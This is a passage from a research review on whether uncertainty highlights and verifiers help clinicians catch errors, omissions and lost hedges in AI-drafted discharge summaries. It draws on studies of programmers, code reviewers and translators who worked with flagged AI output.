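| Dropped negation | "No chest pain" becomes "chest pain" | Sometimes catches it | Catches it if other drafts keep the "no" | Probably catches it |
| Relative's diagnosis | The mother's breast cancer becomes the patient's | Often misses it | Catches it if the drafts differ | Catches it if the transcript names the right speaker |
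| Routine instruction | "Continue antibiotics at home", which no doctor advised | Misses it | Misses it if most drafts add it | Catches it if missing evidence is enough for a flag |

The copied stroke is the hardest case because the summary is faithful to the source record. A false statement that the record supports isn't a hallucination, so CARE's failure rate doesn't count it. Repetition also makes the error look safer. If 12 notes mention the stroke, the model will write it with high probability, every draft will include it, and the verifier will find 12 supporting sentences.

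*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measured how often interpreter errors in simulated consultations reached the note. Of 20 errors, one commercial scribe carried over 11 and another 12. When the interpreter had misreported the patient's words, the first scribe carried over eight of ten errors and the second all ten. When the interpreter had misreported the clinician's words, they carried over only three and two of the ten, probably because the recording also contained what the clinician had said. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted invented details in clinical prompts and found that models repeated or elaborated on them.

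A wrong transcript causes the same problem. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". If those words are in the transcript, a verifier that checks the note against it will find them supported. A cardiologist would spot this error immediately, but might miss one drug transcribed as another.

Whether software can flag an outdated medication list depends on the data it was given. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) had 19 hospital staff rate summaries of data from a cancer-care app. Summaries with outdated data got some of the lowest ratings, 2.5 to 3 out of 5. Apparent dosing errors lowered the overall quality rating to 2, and the researchers traced these errors to medication information that the model had never received. A verifier with the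 same incomplete input couldn't have detected that anything was missing.

When a summary drops a negation, the missing word has no token to score, so the only trace is in the probability of the word that took its place. Suppose that after "Patient reports" the model gave "chest" a probability of 0.50 and "no" 0.45. The choice was nearly even, but a system that flags tokens below 0.40 would not flag "chest". A verifier that checks the summary against the record has a better chance of catching the error because the record contradicts the sentence.

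In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe drafts that gave a patient their spouse's transplant status, and another that included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, notes that such errors can arise when the software decides who is speaking. If it labels a husband's words as the patient's, every draft and the verifier rely on the same mislabeled transcript. The verifier can catch only the mix-ups that happen later, when the model writes the note.

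Invented routine instructions are hard to detect for a different reason, which is that nothing in the record contradicts them. The cardiology scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history. *CuraView* (2026) makes the same point about invented events in general, which software can suspect only because supporting evidence is missing. A developer therefore has to decide whether missing evidence is enough to flag a statement. Flagging on that basis would also catch reasonable inferences, such as the mention of diabetes in Abridge's metformin example, but requiring more would let the invented instruction through. The choice may matter more with newer models, which according to *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tend to produce plausible but unverifiable content instead of outright fabrications.

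### How many errors are confident

In the RadFlag test on chest X-ray reports, 72% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences were each supported by at least six of ten other drafts. This is a rough figure for clinical text.

Confident errors can be counted more directly with medical exam questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had each model state its confidence. They counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if the stated confidence was above 0.8. The last column is calculated from the other two.

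| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong with high confidence | Share of errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 21.6% | 18.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4% | 24.8% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% | 22.2% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.2% | 49.8% | 99% |

GPT-5 is much better here, but its average stated confidence was 0.81, so flagging everything below 0.8 would probably also mark many correct answers. Its advantage also shrank when the researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its high-confidence errors rose from 3.4% to 18.6% of all answers. A summarizer that hasn't received the latest notes is in a somewhat similar position, although it writes a summary rather than choosing from a list.

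Work on general-knowledge questions suggests that combining scores won't catch all of these errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied cases where small models gave a wrong answer despite having the right one in memory. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, and the high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more consistently than the others. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of errors with both high token probability and low semantic entropy, which neither score would have flagged.

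Models that admit doubt more often may make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to detect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two models factual questions, each worded in many ways. They looked at wrong answers for which no rewording led the model to answer correctly or admit doubt. They call these errors confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, errors that vary from one run to the next.

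These persistent errors made up 36% of all errors at first, but only 4% once some of the prompts invited the model to say "I don't know". Most of the others turned into admissions of doubt. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors before this change and 50% of those that remained afterward, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model expressed doubt in its answer, which a reader could have noticed without a flag. If clinical summarizers follow this pattern, a model that writes "dose unclear" when it is unsure will produce safer drafts, but flags based on its uncertainty will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

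Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more overconfident. When they compared predictions with and without the record, the best AUPRC on AI summaries was 0.28 to 0.31 with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but only 0.19 to 0.21 with models of 70 billion. But they also sampled the larger models' layers more sparsely, which could explain some of the drop.

### Doubt in the model and doubt in the record

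*Record doubt* is uncertainty in the source record, such as an unconfirmed diagnosis, conflicting accounts or an unfinished test. *Model doubt* is the software's uncertainty about what to write. A good summary reproduces record doubt, and a flag is meant to signal model doubt, but uncertainty scores can easily reflect either one.

Suppose a radiologist reads a poor-quality scan and writes "possible pulmonary embolism", meaning a possible blood clot in the lung. The software generates ten extra drafts, of which four keep "possible" and six state "pulmonary embolism" as a fact. Like RadFlag, it flags any sentence that fewer than six drafts support. If it treats the two phrases as different claims, the results are:

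| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the record? | Drafts that support it | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible pulmonary embolism" | Yes | 4 of 10 | Yes |
| "Pulmonary embolism" | No | 6 of 10 | No |

Highlighting would send the clinician to check the faithful sentence but not the hardened one, which could lead a GP to continue blood thinners for months. Semantic entropy would be 0.67 in both cases. Token probabilities can also get the order wrong. The model could have written "suspected", "probable" or "query" instead of "possible", so the probability of "possible" might be only 0.35. "Pulmonary embolism" is a stock phrase that already appears in the record, and each of its tokens might have a probability above 0.95.

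A verifier should do better, since the record doesn't support the definite statement, but it must treat one word as decisive, which judge models don't always do. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a judge model that agreed well with human reviewers overall but accepted 16 of 30 answers that they had rejected as invalid or uncertain. The task was clinical prediction from images, so the rate for summaries could be quite different.

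Conflicting notes in the record can make the model uncertain too. Suppose a woman tripped according to the ambulance report but blacked out according to the ward note. If some sampled drafts use one account and some the other, sampling will flag the sentence. The flag is useful because a blackout needs investigation and the two accounts need reconciling. But if every draft uses the longer ward note, the summary will omit the conflict and sampling won't flag it. A verifier could even flag the best sentence, "accounts differ on whether she lost consciousness", because no single sentence in the record supports it.

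When a test result is pending, the model may fill in the usual outcome. If blood cultures are unfinished at discharge, "blood cultures negative" may be the more predictable phrase, so only a verifier is likely to catch the error. "Blood cultures pending" is correct, but goes out of date if the laboratory reports bacteria the next day. No score calculated at discharge can flag that change. The GP needs a reminder that somebody must follow up the result, which is different from a warning that the sentence may be wrong.

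Xiao and colleagues tested a mathematical method designed to separate uncertainty caused by ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by the model. Its AUROC for finding unsupported words was only 0.57 to 0.60 with the two medical models they report in detail. This test did not measure whether the method attributed uncertainty to the right source.

### How often summaries lose a hedge

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how well models preserve hedges such as "possible" and "cannot exclude". They used rules to extract 9,184 findings, and the words qualifying each one, from 1,200 clinical documents. Three models then summarized each document for the next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. A second version of each prompt included an instruction to preserve uncertain statements.

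| Task | Prompt | Kept the original level of certainty | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians | Basic | 43% to 46% | 38% to 42% |
| Summary for clinicians | Told to preserve hedges | 56% to 63% | 24% to 29% |
| Version for patients | Basic | 34% to 39% | 43% to 45% |
| Version for patients | Told to preserve hedges | 43% to 48% | 34% to 40% |

*The ranges cover the three models. Percentages are of the findings that the model kept at all, which was 50% to 55% in the basic summaries for clinicians.*

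Most of the changes made findings sound more certain. Models made a finding sound less certain in only about 1% to 2% of cases. Documents had an average of 7.65 qualified findings, so a basic summary for clinicians would contain, on average, about one and a half findings wrongly stated as definite. Ordinary documents may have fewer, because Du and colleagues favoured documents with several levels of certainty.

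About a third of the extracted findings were negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these figures may include dropped negations as well as dropped hedges. Dropped negations can be more dangerous. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that the rules had extracted 82% of the findings correctly. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

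Du and colleagues suggest that models drop hedges because they favor brevity and fluency over preserving uncertainty. Failure to understand the hedges doesn't seem to be the main cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78% of 500 qualified findings correctly when asked directly. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of text similarity, was about 82% in every condition, so a developer who relied on it wouldn't notice the lost hedges.

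### Separate marks for the two kinds of doubt

When a summary drops a hedge, the clinician may also read it less carefully. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) argues that a confidently worded answer can produce a "false resolution of uncertainty", in which the clinician feels that the question is settled and loses the unease that would have prompted another look. The paper is about clinicians who consult AI for advice, but a summary that turns a possible diagnosis into a definite one could have the same effect.

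One solution would be to highlight only the model's uncertainty and leave uncertainty from the record in the wording. A separate check could compare how certain each finding is in the summary and in the record, and show a note such as "radiology report: possible". Du and colleagues recommend evaluating separately whether uncertainty is preserved, and suggest checking the text after generation. Kim and colleagues likewise want researchers to report explicit expressions of doubt separately from confident errors. Neither group tested a display with clinicians.

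There are several objections to such a design:

- The check would make mistakes of its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash was weakest on findings described as "possible", with an F1 score of 0.67. The test also had no category for findings that are definitely present, so it doesn't show how well the model would notice "possible pulmonary embolism" becoming "pulmonary embolism".
- Doubt can be resolved during the stay. If a second scan confirms the embolism on day three, the definite statement is correct, and a check against the first report would produce a false alarm.
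- Some sentences would need both marks. In the case of the woman who fell, the model's doubt comes directly from the conflict in the record.
- Clinicians may not agree on how much doubt a phrase expresses, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

Showing the original wording beside the sentence avoids some of these problems, because the clinician can judge whether the difference matters. This seems more useful than a second colour, as long as the software finds the most recent relevant entry.

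### Omissions and flags on the source record

Flags on summary sentences can't mark an omission, because an omitted fact has no text to score. Repeated sampling could help a little, since a fact that appears in nine other drafts but not in this one is a plausible omission. But this method would still miss a fact that the model leaves out of every draft, so a more thorough check has to start from the record.

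Two reviews of AI summaries suggest how much such a check could matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians who reviewed 147 chart summaries found 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. The gap was smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

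The main difficulty is deciding which facts belong in the summary, since a good summary leaves most of the record out. CARE asks a judge model to rate the importance of every source sentence. OmitEHR instead learns importance from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It works in three steps:

1. *Learn what doctors include.* GPT-5-mini labelled 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 hospital admissions according to whether the doctor's account of the stay reflected their content. A smaller model learned to predict these labels.
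2. *Rank the new record.* The smaller model scores every sentence in a new patient's notes and keeps the 100 highest.
3. *Check the summary.* A judge model looks for each of the 100 in the AI summary. Those it can't find become candidate omissions.

The result is a list of sentences from the record, which the clinician can read beside the draft. Producing the list took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 US cents per summary.

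Lin and colleagues tested the list on 25 admissions against a system that used GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every source sentence. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each admission, without knowing which system had produced them.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini rating every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
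| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Admissions with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Nearly every summary therefore lacked something that both clinicians considered important. But the clinicians disagreed about 70 of the 141 candidates, so the precision of the list is between 28% and 56%, depending on whose judgement counts. At half a minute per candidate, checking ten would take five minutes, on top of the time for any flags in the summary.

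The review measured precision but not sensitivity, because finding every omission would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. Only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labelled as reflected in the doctor's account were among the 100 highest-ranked. Some of the others may repeat the same facts, but an important sentence outside the top 100 would never be checked. The review also included no control candidates, such as facts the summary already covered, so it can't show how often the clinicians would confirm a false omission. Each candidate came with a model-written explanation, which may have influenced the clinicians' decisions.

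Because the system learns from past summaries, it also learns to overlook what they left out. If doctors often left out requests for repeat X-rays, the system may rank such requests too low to be checked. It also looks for important facts in the record without testing whether they are true, so it could list the false stroke from 2019 as an omission when a summary had correctly left it out.

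## Experiments with programmers reviewing highlighted code

Offline tests measure how many errors a score would flag, but not how people respond to the flags. One of the few controlled experiments on this response comes from programming. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlight with no highlights.

### Three programs and two kinds of highlight

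Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. They had ten minutes per program and could run unit tests at any time. These tests automatically check whether code gives the right output. Half of the programmers had used Python for more than five years, but 16 had never worked with an AI coding tool.

Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. The researchers assigned programs to conditions at random.

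To find out what people were likely to edit, the researchers first had nine other programmers fix the same Codex programs, with six working on each. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed or deleted it, which marked 203 characters across the three programs. They then set the probability threshold at 0.694, which marked 205 characters. The totals are similar, but the amounts in individual programs are not. The edit highlights clustered in the most faulty program, UGLY NUMBER, while BASE 7 had just one, on a surplus "0".

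Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this edit predictor as a best case. The hospital equivalent would be to have six colleagues correct a discharge summary before the physician opens it, and then to highlight the parts most of them changed.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
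| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Programmers who ranked the tool first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights. The advantage of edit highlights over no highlights was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.066), although the time limit probably made it look smaller than it was. The differences in tests passed were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of highlight made the code more accurate.

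Even the edit highlights got a usefulness rating just below the neutral midpoint of 4. Some programmers said they didn't know what to do with a marked token, because the mark didn't show whether to delete it, add something or distrust the whole line.

### Why the probability highlights fell on correct code

Codex's uncertainty was often highest at the start of something new, such as a function, a loop or a variable name, where many continuations were reasonable. In BASE 7, the probability highlights fell on words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of which were correct.

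The probability highlights also missed obvious errors. In UGLY NUMBER, Codex had used "end" as a keyword, though Python has no such keyword, and had given the function the wrong name. Neither error was improbable enough to be highlighted. In the third program, MOST COMMON WORD, the probability highlights marked one of the two errors, and the edit highlights marked both.

Programmers evidently didn't change code just because it was highlighted. They left 73.9% of the tokens with probability highlights unchanged, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens when they had no highlight. One programmer said of these highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Edit highlights had a much larger effect, lowering the share of tokens left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%.

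### Did programmers neglect the unmarked code?

With edit highlights, programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged. This difference does not by itself show that highlights made programmers neglect unmarked code, because the second figure includes the tokens that the edit highlights would have marked, which people change most often.

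The published rates make it possible to take those tokens out. With edit highlights, 75.3% of all tokens survived, made up of 35.3% of the marked ones and 87.1% of the rest. If x is the share of tokens that were marked,

35.3x + 87.1(1 − x) = 75.3

so x is about 0.228. Without highlights, 53.5% of these same tokens survived. If u is the survival rate of the others in that condition,

53.5 × 0.228 + u × 0.772 = 79.3

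which gives a u of about 86.9%. The comparable figures are therefore 86.9% without highlights and 87.1% with them, so this measure shows no clear neglect.

The recalculation assumes that the marked share was the same in both conditions, but the mix of programs differed slightly. Eleven people corrected UGLY NUMBER in each condition. For BASE 7, the numbers were 11 without highlights and nine with edit highlights, and for MOST COMMON WORD they were eight and 10. If the marked share without highlights was between 20% and 25%, u would be between about 86% and 88%. This range doesn't account for possible differences in survival rates between programs.

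A more serious limitation is that survival measures whether programmers edited tokens, not whether they checked them. Most unmarked tokens were correct, so a programmer would leave nearly the same number unchanged whether they inspected all of them or none. The edit highlights also covered most of the visible errors, so few remained in the unmarked code. In the break-even formula, flag sensitivity was so high that even severe neglect of unmarked code could have done little harm.

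BASE 7 had one error that no highlight could mark. Deleting the surplus "0" made the program pass all the unit tests, but it still failed on one special case that the tests didn't cover.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who missed the special case | 2 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Average time at which they submitted | 7.53 minutes | 9.05 minutes | 6.84 minutes |

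Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the faster submissions may reflect overreliance on the highlights, but they call the analysis inconclusive. The groups are so small that one person changes a group's rate by about ten percentage points. The edit highlight also marked the "0", so it would have saved time even for a programmer who then checked everything else.

In the interviews, several programmers said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlights may only shift automation bias, so that people trust the highlights too much instead of the code.

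### Predicting edits to new code

A real product can't have six people correct every program first, so it has to predict which parts of new code are wrong. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested how well software can do this, using GPT-4o's solutions to 1,368 programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. Each line the repair changed counted as wrong.

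| Score for each line | AUROC | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with five other versions | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o's stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Probe trained on labelled repairs | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.19 to 0.22 |

*The Brier skill scores are for calibrated probabilities.*

The Brier skill score compares the squared error of the predicted probabilities with the squared error from giving every line the average probability. A score of 0 means no improvement over that baseline, and 1 means perfect prediction. Token probability is the weakest option here, as it was in several of the medical tests.

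The probes did best here but transferred poorly to other kinds of code and to ordinary text. The probes Gros and Devanbu trained on artificial exercises had skill scores of 0.05 to 0.08 when tested on GPT-4o's code for real software projects. Agreement with other versions scored 0.19 on the same code. A probe trained only on code detected hallucinations in ordinary text with an AUROC of 0.72, but its skill score was 0.07 after recalibration.

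In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) analysed 24.8 million code suggestions shown during everyday use on about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. All the suggestions came from one small model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers compared the geometric mean of each suggestion's token probabilities with whether the programmer accepted it. Programmers accepted 26% of the suggestions.

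Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and acceptance from 0.301 to 0.092. But the calibrated confidence still barely helped to distinguish the suggestions that programmers accepted from those they rejected. Its Brier skill score was −0.015, slightly worse than predicting the average acceptance rate for every suggestion, and calibrating separately for each programmer raised the score only to 0.020.

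Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of correctness. A programmer can accept a faulty suggestion, or reject a sound one after thinking of something better. Clinicians' edits to AI notes would have the same problem if used as training data. Errors that nobody notices go unedited, so a model trained on those edits would learn to leave similar errors unmarked and would mainly flag the ones clinicians already catch.

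Koohestani and colleagues also surveyed 153 professional developers about how to display confidence. Of these, 51% preferred coloured lines in longer blocks of generated code, 37% preferred a mark on short autocomplete suggestions, and 11% wanted neither. Both designs received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. In separate interviews, developers asked for reasons instead of bare scores, and for thresholds they could adjust. The survey used static pictures, so it recorded what developers thought they would like but did not test whether the marks would help them find errors.

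### Adding alternatives to the highlights

In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tried to fix two weaknesses of probability highlights, which mark harmless choices and miss confident errors. Their coding assistant first scores each token by its entropy. A second model then rates how much each alternative token would change the program, and the assistant raises or lowers the score accordingly. Clicking on a highlight opens a list of alternatives with short explanations.

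Eighteen people, mostly students, each completed two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant, which offered up to five complete versions of the code. Their programs had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the ordinary assistant. With HiLDe, they also spent longer considering a suggestion before accepting it, 76 seconds compared with 36. Since the highlights always came with alternatives and explanations, the experiment can't show how much the highlights contributed.

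In one task, the program had to refuse any file outside a safe folder. With HiLDe, participants often chose an alternative that blocked one way around the restriction, but none chose the function that would also have blocked symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. The only person who blocked both was using the ordinary assistant and had looked up the documentation. This is a single case, but it shows how a list of alternatives can leave the user with a partial fix.

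### Reviewers who start from an AI's comments

The closest test of neglect in code review used written comments instead of highlights. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from comments by GPT-4 in another third, and started from comments that named every planted problem in the rest.

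GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Even so, developers who started from these comments found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without them. Those who started from the comments reported more minor problems, but they didn't report a higher number of serious problems or save time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of d_u, the detection rate for unflagged errors. Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. If that rate also holds for the planted problems, they found about 37% of all planted problems by keeping GPT-4's comments. To reach 50%, they must have found another 13% themselves, out of the 58% that GPT-4 had missed, so d_u is about 22% (13/58). The estimate combines averages with a median, so it could easily be off by several points.

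The comments may have caused little or no neglect, even though d_u was 22% and developers working alone found 50% of the problems. Developers working alone may have found a smaller share of the problems that GPT-4 missed.

Tufano and colleagues also found that reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments focused on the places those comments pointed to. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, while developers working alone commented on 484. Part of this difference arises because reviewers who keep the same comments mark the same lines. But together with the unchanged detection rate, it is the strongest sign in these experiments that flags can draw attention away from other errors.

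In reviews that started from a complete list of the planted problems, developers usually reported all of them but took about as long as the others, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Similarly, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes in industry, in which developers acted on many automated comments but changes took longer on average to close.

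Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated comments only after the reviewer has finished. A hospital could likewise show flags only after the clinician has read the summary. This would keep the flags from influencing the first read but give up most of the hoped-for time saving.

### Where reviewers look

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how colouring a passage affects reading. In this eye-tracking experiment, 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but highlights and labels in two of the files marked some passages as AI-generated. Each of these passages was labelled for some participants and not for others.

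Participants looked longer at labelled passages. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage of 25 lines, and negligible for very short ones. The distance between successive points where their eyes rested didn't change, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they scanned just as thoroughly. Yet 20 of the 32 participants said the labels hadn't changed how they reviewed the code.

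Like the blue background in Dragon Copilot, these labels show who wrote the text, not how doubtful it is. The experiment compared the same passages with and without a label, so it doesn't show whether people took the extra time away from the surrounding code. It also didn't measure how many errors people found.

### Code can be run, but a summary can't

Programmers in the highlighting experiment could run tests that revealed remaining errors, which limited the harm from neglecting unhighlighted code. The BASE 7 special case got through because no test covered it. Discharge summaries have no such tests, so a wrong apixaban dose with no flag could get through in the same way. All the programs also contained errors, and failing tests kept prompting the programmers to look for them. For both reasons, the experiment may underestimate the harm that neglect could do in a hospital.

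False flags may also take clinicians longer to dismiss. A programmer can see at a glance that a highlighted "return" is correct, but a clinician can't judge a highlighted "5 mg" without opening the record. Clinicians may therefore not ignore probability highlights as the programmers did, and could waste time checking them. Offering alternatives, as HiLDe does, would also be riskier in a summary. A programmer can choose the safer of two security functions from general knowledge, but a clinician needs the patient's record to know which of two doses is right, and a list makes it easy to pick one without checking.

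Probability highlights tend to mark harmless wording, and they should do the same in summaries. No highlight can mark text that is missing, whether from code or from a summary. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest using notes in the margin for missing text.

The nearest clinical equivalent of a unit test is an automatic comparison with structured data, such as the current prescription or the latest creatinine result. This could catch the wrong apixaban dose if the pharmacist's change had reached the prescribing system. It couldn't check whether a patient had tripped or blacked out, because only the notes can show that.

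## Experiments with translators and with people reading chatbot answers

Translators who correct machine translations find errors by comparing two texts, as a clinician does when checking a summary against a record. Programmers can run unit tests, so translators' response to highlights may be a better guide to clinical review. Translators are also expected to read everything, as a clinician would in a full read with flags. People who read chatbot answers don't have to read everything and often have less reason to check.

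### Planted errors in machine translations

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, worked with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main task. Half of the 24 corrected translations from English into Italian and half into Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by an open model called NLLB. Each translator worked with one of four displays, so there were three people per display in each language:

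- *No highlights.*
- *Uncertainty highlights.* The researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of it switched off, and marked the words whose probability varied most.
- *Trained highlights.* A second model, trained on errors that people had marked in other translations, picked out the suspect words.
- *Human-made highlights.* These marked text that at least two of three other translators had changed. They were meant as a best case, like the edit highlights in the programming experiment.

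The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, a deleted "no" and wrong acronyms. Other translators marked all the errors that remained in a sample of 148 text segments.

| | No highlights | Uncertainty | Trained | Human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 100% | 62% | 65% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Serious errors left, Italian | 19 | 42 | 28 | 6 |
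| Serious errors left, Dutch | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 |

*The last two rows are averages per translator. Before correction, the sample had 55 serious errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.*

Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors, but these figures are percentage points. The relative increase was about 40%. Six translators used each display, and each had 13 planted errors to correct, so the gain was 13 to 15 more corrections out of a possible 78.

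Part of the gain came from errors that people tend to miss, which is where highlights can help most. Translators without highlights corrected none of three wrong acronyms, while those with highlights corrected them 25% to 58% of the time.

The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error, yet translators corrected only 60% of them. The earlier worked example assumed that reviewers find 90% of flagged errors. If a system flagged 70% of errors and clinicians found only 60% of those, the flags alone would lead them to 42% of all errors, less than the 50% they found without flags in that example.

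The human-made highlights missed about a third of the planted errors, because fewer than two of the three professionals who supplied the highlights had changed the text there. Agreement between readers is a poor standard for errors that careful readers overlook.

The planted errors also made the automatic highlights look more sensitive than they were on ordinary text. The automatic highlights covered only 24% to 37% of the characters that translators changed when working without highlights. The uncertainty score in particular may have detected the planted errors easily, because the model had not written them and would have assigned them a low probability. Studies that plant errors in clinical summaries could have the same problem.

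The results for all serious errors are less favourable to highlights. In four of the six groups with highlights, translators left more serious errors than colleagues without highlights. The largest gap was in Italian, where translators with uncertainty highlights left 42 serious errors and those without highlights left 19. With only three translators in each group, one careless or careful person could account for much of the difference, so these results don't show that highlights caused the extra errors. The encouraging result on planted errors needs the same caution.

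### What translators did with the unmarked text

Three planted errors had no trained highlight in either language, so they give a rough test of whether highlights lead translators to neglect unflagged text. Translators who saw the trained highlights corrected these errors 36% of the time on average, little different from the 39% for translators who saw no highlights. The highlights did help with the six errors they marked in both languages, which translators corrected 78% of the time with the trained highlights and 61% of the time with none.

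The most worrying of the three unmarked errors was an addition to the text, the planted error most like a hallucination. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six who saw trained highlights did. Translators who saw highlights elsewhere in the text corrected the other two errors, both acronyms, slightly more often than those without highlights.

Sarti and colleagues also measured how much translators who had never seen the highlights edited the passages that were highlighted for others. This gives separate editing rates for flagged and unflagged text in both groups, as a measurement of d_u requires, although it counts edits instead of errors found.

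| Biomedical text | Italian, highlighted text | Italian, other text | Dutch, highlighted text | Dutch, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 6% → 18% | 2% → 8% | 17% → 17% | 8% → 7% |
| Trained | 5% → 18% | 2% → 11% | 21% → 20% | 9% → 6% |
| Human-made | 8% → 26% | 2% → 5% | 20% → 21% | 8% → 5% |

*Share of characters changed. The first figure is for translators who saw no highlights, and the second is for those who did.*

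The Italian translators with highlights changed more text than those without, even in passages that weren't highlighted. This looks like general alertness rather than neglect of the unhighlighted text. With automatic highlights, however, the extra editing did not result in fewer serious errors than in the group without highlights.

The Dutch translators who saw highlights changed the highlighted text about as much as translators without highlights did, but they changed the rest less, as they would if they were neglecting it. The drop was larger on social media posts, where they changed 7–11% of the unhighlighted characters, compared with 15–17% for translators without highlights.

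But one person explains most of the Dutch difference. The three Dutch translators without highlights, chosen to include a fast, an average and a slow worker, changed 2%, 19% and 10% of the biomedical text respectively. The averages for all four Dutch translators at each speed, including the one without highlights, were 3%, 11% and 12%. Only the translator of average speed was far from the average for their group, and this person also changed 32% of the social media text.

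Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the two languages. Individual habits seem at least as likely, since each comparison rests on three people who worked without highlights. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out neglect.

### What the best-case highlights failed to add

No display made translators consistently faster. After the main task, everyone corrected more texts without highlights, so the researchers could compare each person's speed on the two sets. On biomedical text, two-thirds of the translators who had used highlights were slower with them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with them, by up to three times.

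Sarti and colleagues think the kind of error may explain this. A translator has to look up a doubtful medical term but can fix an awkward phrase in a moment. Most flags on a discharge summary would be the kind that require looking something up.

Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Some had noticed that some errors were not highlighted, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. This is sensible when the scorer has low sensitivity, and it would protect d_u, but it gives up any time saving.

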